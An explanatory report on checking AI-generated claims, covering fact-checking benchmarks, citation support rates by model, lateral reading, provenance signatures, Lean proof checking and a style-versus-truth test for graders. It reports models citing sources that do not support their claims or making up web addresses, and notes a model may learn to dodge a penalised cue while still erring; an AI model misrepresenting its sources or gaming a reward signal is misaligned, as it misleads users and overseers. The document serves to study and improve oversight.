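Search helped all three models, while reasoning without evidence helped only two. An audit confirmed 90.3% of the labels it examined, so even a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong about one time in ten. Grok cited about 22 pages per claim, and search fees are tens of dollars per thousand sources, according to the paper. At $20 per thousand, checking one claim would cost about 44 cents.

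Finding the right evidence is harder than reading it. Older systems' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues replaced the evidence the systems had found with the correct evidence (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, 2026). Current models do very well once they have the evidence. A system that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2% on pairs of scientific claims (*SciTrue*, 2026).

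Scores are much lower when a system must find adequate evidence as well as reach the right verdict. In a contest on claims that combine images and text, the winner scored 0.55 out of 1 (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*).

Evidence can also mislead a fact-checker. Usmanova and colleagues found that, on climate claims from social media, programs given only the claim did better than systems also given search results. The claims' wording apparently revealed some of the labels, so a surface cue affected the results even in a test of fact-checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026), misleading edits to the evidence cut a small model's accuracy on English claims from 80% to 17%.

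False alarms are a problem here too. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate claims that PolitiFact had checked by how misleading they were. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged 91% of the false or mostly false claims, but also 34% of the true or mostly true ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, slightly below the 2.9 of the average lie detector. If one claim in ten were false, only 23% of the flagged claims would be false. There might be fewer false alarms on ordinary claims, because fact-checkers tend to pick true claims that sound doubtful.

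Some of these errors are really disagreements about the standard. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experienced fact-checkers judge claims from chatbots' answers about the news. The fact-checkers' agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed mostly over strictness, such as how much evidence is enough to support a claim about what "most states" say. An AI checker reached a macro F1 of 0.69 and tended to call too many claims false. But senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the AI had rejected and the original fact-checkers had accepted, and found 60% of the rejections correct or at least debatable.

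### Opening the cited sources

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked research reports by 14 models for all three failures. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
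| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the claim is right. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the sources were still on topic, so a long reference list would have looked just as good.

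These figures may be too harsh because Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and counted uncertain cases as failures. Earlier tests found that 78–94% of citations supported their claims, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). That paper also reports that models made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, a failure the earlier tests didn't measure.

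*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) studied conversations donated by users. Only 1–2% of citations were made up, but the citation directly after a claim supported it just 30–46% of the time. Often the support was on another page that the chatbot had cited, or on one it had found but not cited. For at least 15–20% of claims, none of these pages supported the claim. Those claims scored lowest for factual accuracy (2.84, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT's claims with a supporting citation next to them), so a fact-checker could start with them.

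A program can easily test thousands of links, but someone or something has to read each source to see whether it supports the claim. Without that step, users can't tell which citations are useful, and voters on Search Arena favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Skipping even the simplest test can have serious consequences. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a database of 2,292 court cases involving AI-generated material that was fabricated or suspect.

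Readers can open a source to see what it says, but the source itself can be wrong. In Wilde and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources on average, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim.

### Leaving the page

A reader can also check who is behind a page. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge live websites. The historians and students often trusted features that a site's owner can easily manipulate. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site and opened new browser tabs to see what others said about it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

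This can take only a few minutes, and it gives a reader evidence that the site's owner doesn't fully control. But it tests the source more than the claim, so it can miss an error in a good newspaper. It also depends on skilful searching. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students left the page but searched badly, for instance by omitting quotation marks when looking for an exact phrase. A new site may have no reputation to find, and its owner can publish machine-written praise elsewhere.

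Schools can teach lateral reading. In spring 2019, researchers tested this in a government course at six high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska, where half the students followed the usual curriculum. The research team reported in Education Week that students who learned lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with the others.

Other trials found smaller gains. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, g = 0.55. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average trained person would outscore 71% of untrained people. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all teaching methods, the effect on judgements of credibility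 was only 0.29, compared with 0.51 on how people searched.

The benefits of brief training may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Training in lateral reading and in searching for specific claims produced small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the trained groups from the control group.

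### Records, signatures and follow-up questions

The past record of an author or system gives a starting estimate of how often it is right. Creating that record takes a lot of work because somebody has to check the earlier claims, but it is easy to use afterward. Newcomers have no record, as first-time applicants found when employers turned to reputation.

An AI system's track record applies to a particular version and task. On a test of whether models add unsupported claims when summarising a document, *GauntletScore* gives an error rate of 12.1% for Gemini 4 Argon and 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who trusted the newer model because of the older one's record would have been too confident.

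Who compiled the record also matters. In Wilde and colleagues' tests, 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers contained a false claim, compared with 24.6% to 42.9% for the other three systems. But the checker that counted the false claims was built on GPT models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. ChatGPT may well be more accurate, but a checker built on another company's model would give better evidence of it.

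Signed provenance data shows who vouched for a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if even one character has changed. C2PA, an industry standard, uses such signatures to record the origin and editing history of images, video and other files.

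Verifying a digital signature takes almost no effort, although publishers must manage their keys and readers need software that supports the standard. It can expose a forged press release if the real company signs all of its releases. But a company can sign a false statement, and someone who steals its key can sign anything in its name. Signatures are also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or copies text into an email. A missing signature is therefore suspicious only if the supposed author always signs and the signature should still be attached.

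Follow-up questions test whether an account is consistent. An editor can ask a columnist to explain an argument without notes, and a user can ask a chatbot the same question several times. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a mistaken writer or model will keep repeating the same error. Liars can also be consistent, and GPT-3.5 usually was when it lied.

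Pavlíček and colleagues measured what repetition adds. A small model judged 300 claims, each with the same set of evidence passages, and got 186 right, or 62%. It then judged each claim five times with the passages in a different order, and the majority verdict was right for 196 claims. If the five readings had been independent, each with a 62% chance of being right, a majority would have been right for about 215:

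0.62⁵ + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² = 0.72

Repeated readings gave only a third of that improvement at about five times the cost, which suggests that they often contained the same mistakes. Different models can also share mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance.

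### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers the clearest alternative to judging a text by how it reads. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof for a computer to check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel doesn't process the prose around a proof, so a confident introduction can't help a faulty proof pass.

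In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Readers can repeatedly miss such an error in a well-written proof, but it would stop a formal proof from passing Lean's check.

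The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the prose. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 makes this statement false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the condition accidentally read "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would then accept a short proof, which would prove nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

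The Lean code can also prove less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume the check covered the whole conjecture.

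An expert can usually compare the statements quickly, but some depend on very long definitions. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI system used them to prove the theorem.

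Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena post's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. The kernel can also contain errors. Lean's developers have had to deal with a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs.

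*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read are an obvious danger.

People overseeing an AI system don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof. They can concentrate on the statement and its definitions instead of following every step. The same approach works for software when someone can write down exactly what a program must do. It can't establish the date a bridge opened or whether a policy is wise.

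### A swap test for graders

Most answers still need a human or model grader, and developers can measure how much style affects that grader. They take a set of correct answers and write four versions of each: true and plain, true and polished, false and plain, and false and polished. To make a false version, they change one fact, such as a date, and keep the length and tone the same. The grader then scores every version for correctness without seeing the others.

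Suppose a grader gives these average scores out of 10:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 8 |
| False | 4 | 7 |

Polishing an answer without changing its content raises its score by 2 points if the answer is true and 3 if it is false. A true answer scores 2 points higher than a false one when both are plain, and 1 point higher when both are polished.

effect of style = ((8 − 6) + (7 − 4)) / 2 = 2.5

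effect of truth = ((6 − 4) + (8 − 7)) / 2 = 1.5

Style moves this grader's score 1 point more than truth does, so a polished false answer (7) beats a plain true one (6). The table also shows that polish makes the grader worse at telling true answers from false ones, halving the gap between their scores from 2 points to 1.

Including all four versions prevents a grader from passing by following a simple rule. A grader that marked down polished writing would have got a perfect score in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but here its ratings would be lower for polished versions and would not depend on whether a version was true.

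The developers should check the rewritten answers, because changing the tone can add or remove claims. They should also have the grader score some identical texts twice to find out how much its scores vary by chance. If the score difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 2 points across answers, the average difference over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.2 points.

Shah's results show why a test of truth is needed. Misleading evidence lowered the accuracy of the models' verdicts faster than it lowered a model judge's scores for their reasoning. A developer who watched only those scores would have underestimated how much accuracy had fallen.

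### Using cheap cues to decide what to check first

When there is too much text to check all of it, a surface cue can help people decide where to start. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI-written answers, 500 of them wrong, and its staff can check 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 errors. If they check 1,000 answers flagged by a cue, and 200 of those are wrong, they will find four times as many.

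This works only if nobody is optimising against the cue. A spammer who knows the rule can reword a text until it passes, and the flagged group might then contain only 20 errors, fewer than a random sample would. Training can have the same effect without bad intent. If a developer penalises the cue in a reward model, the language model may learn to avoid it while still making the errors.

The company also has to know how often the cue fails on current text. It could use 900 checks on flagged answers and 100 on a random sample of the rest. It would find about 183 errors instead of 200, but it could tell from the sample whether the cue was missing more errors than before. After ten such batches, it would expect to have found about 33 errors in the 1,000 unflagged answers it had checked. If it found 70, the cue would probably have become less reliable, perhaps because the company had changed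 models.

Finally, another check has to catch the wrong answers that the cue misses. In this example, it misses 300. That may be acceptable for drafts that an expert will read before publication, but not for medical advice that goes straight to patients. Even for drafts, a flag should only move an answer up the review queue, because 800 of the 1,000 flagged answers are right.
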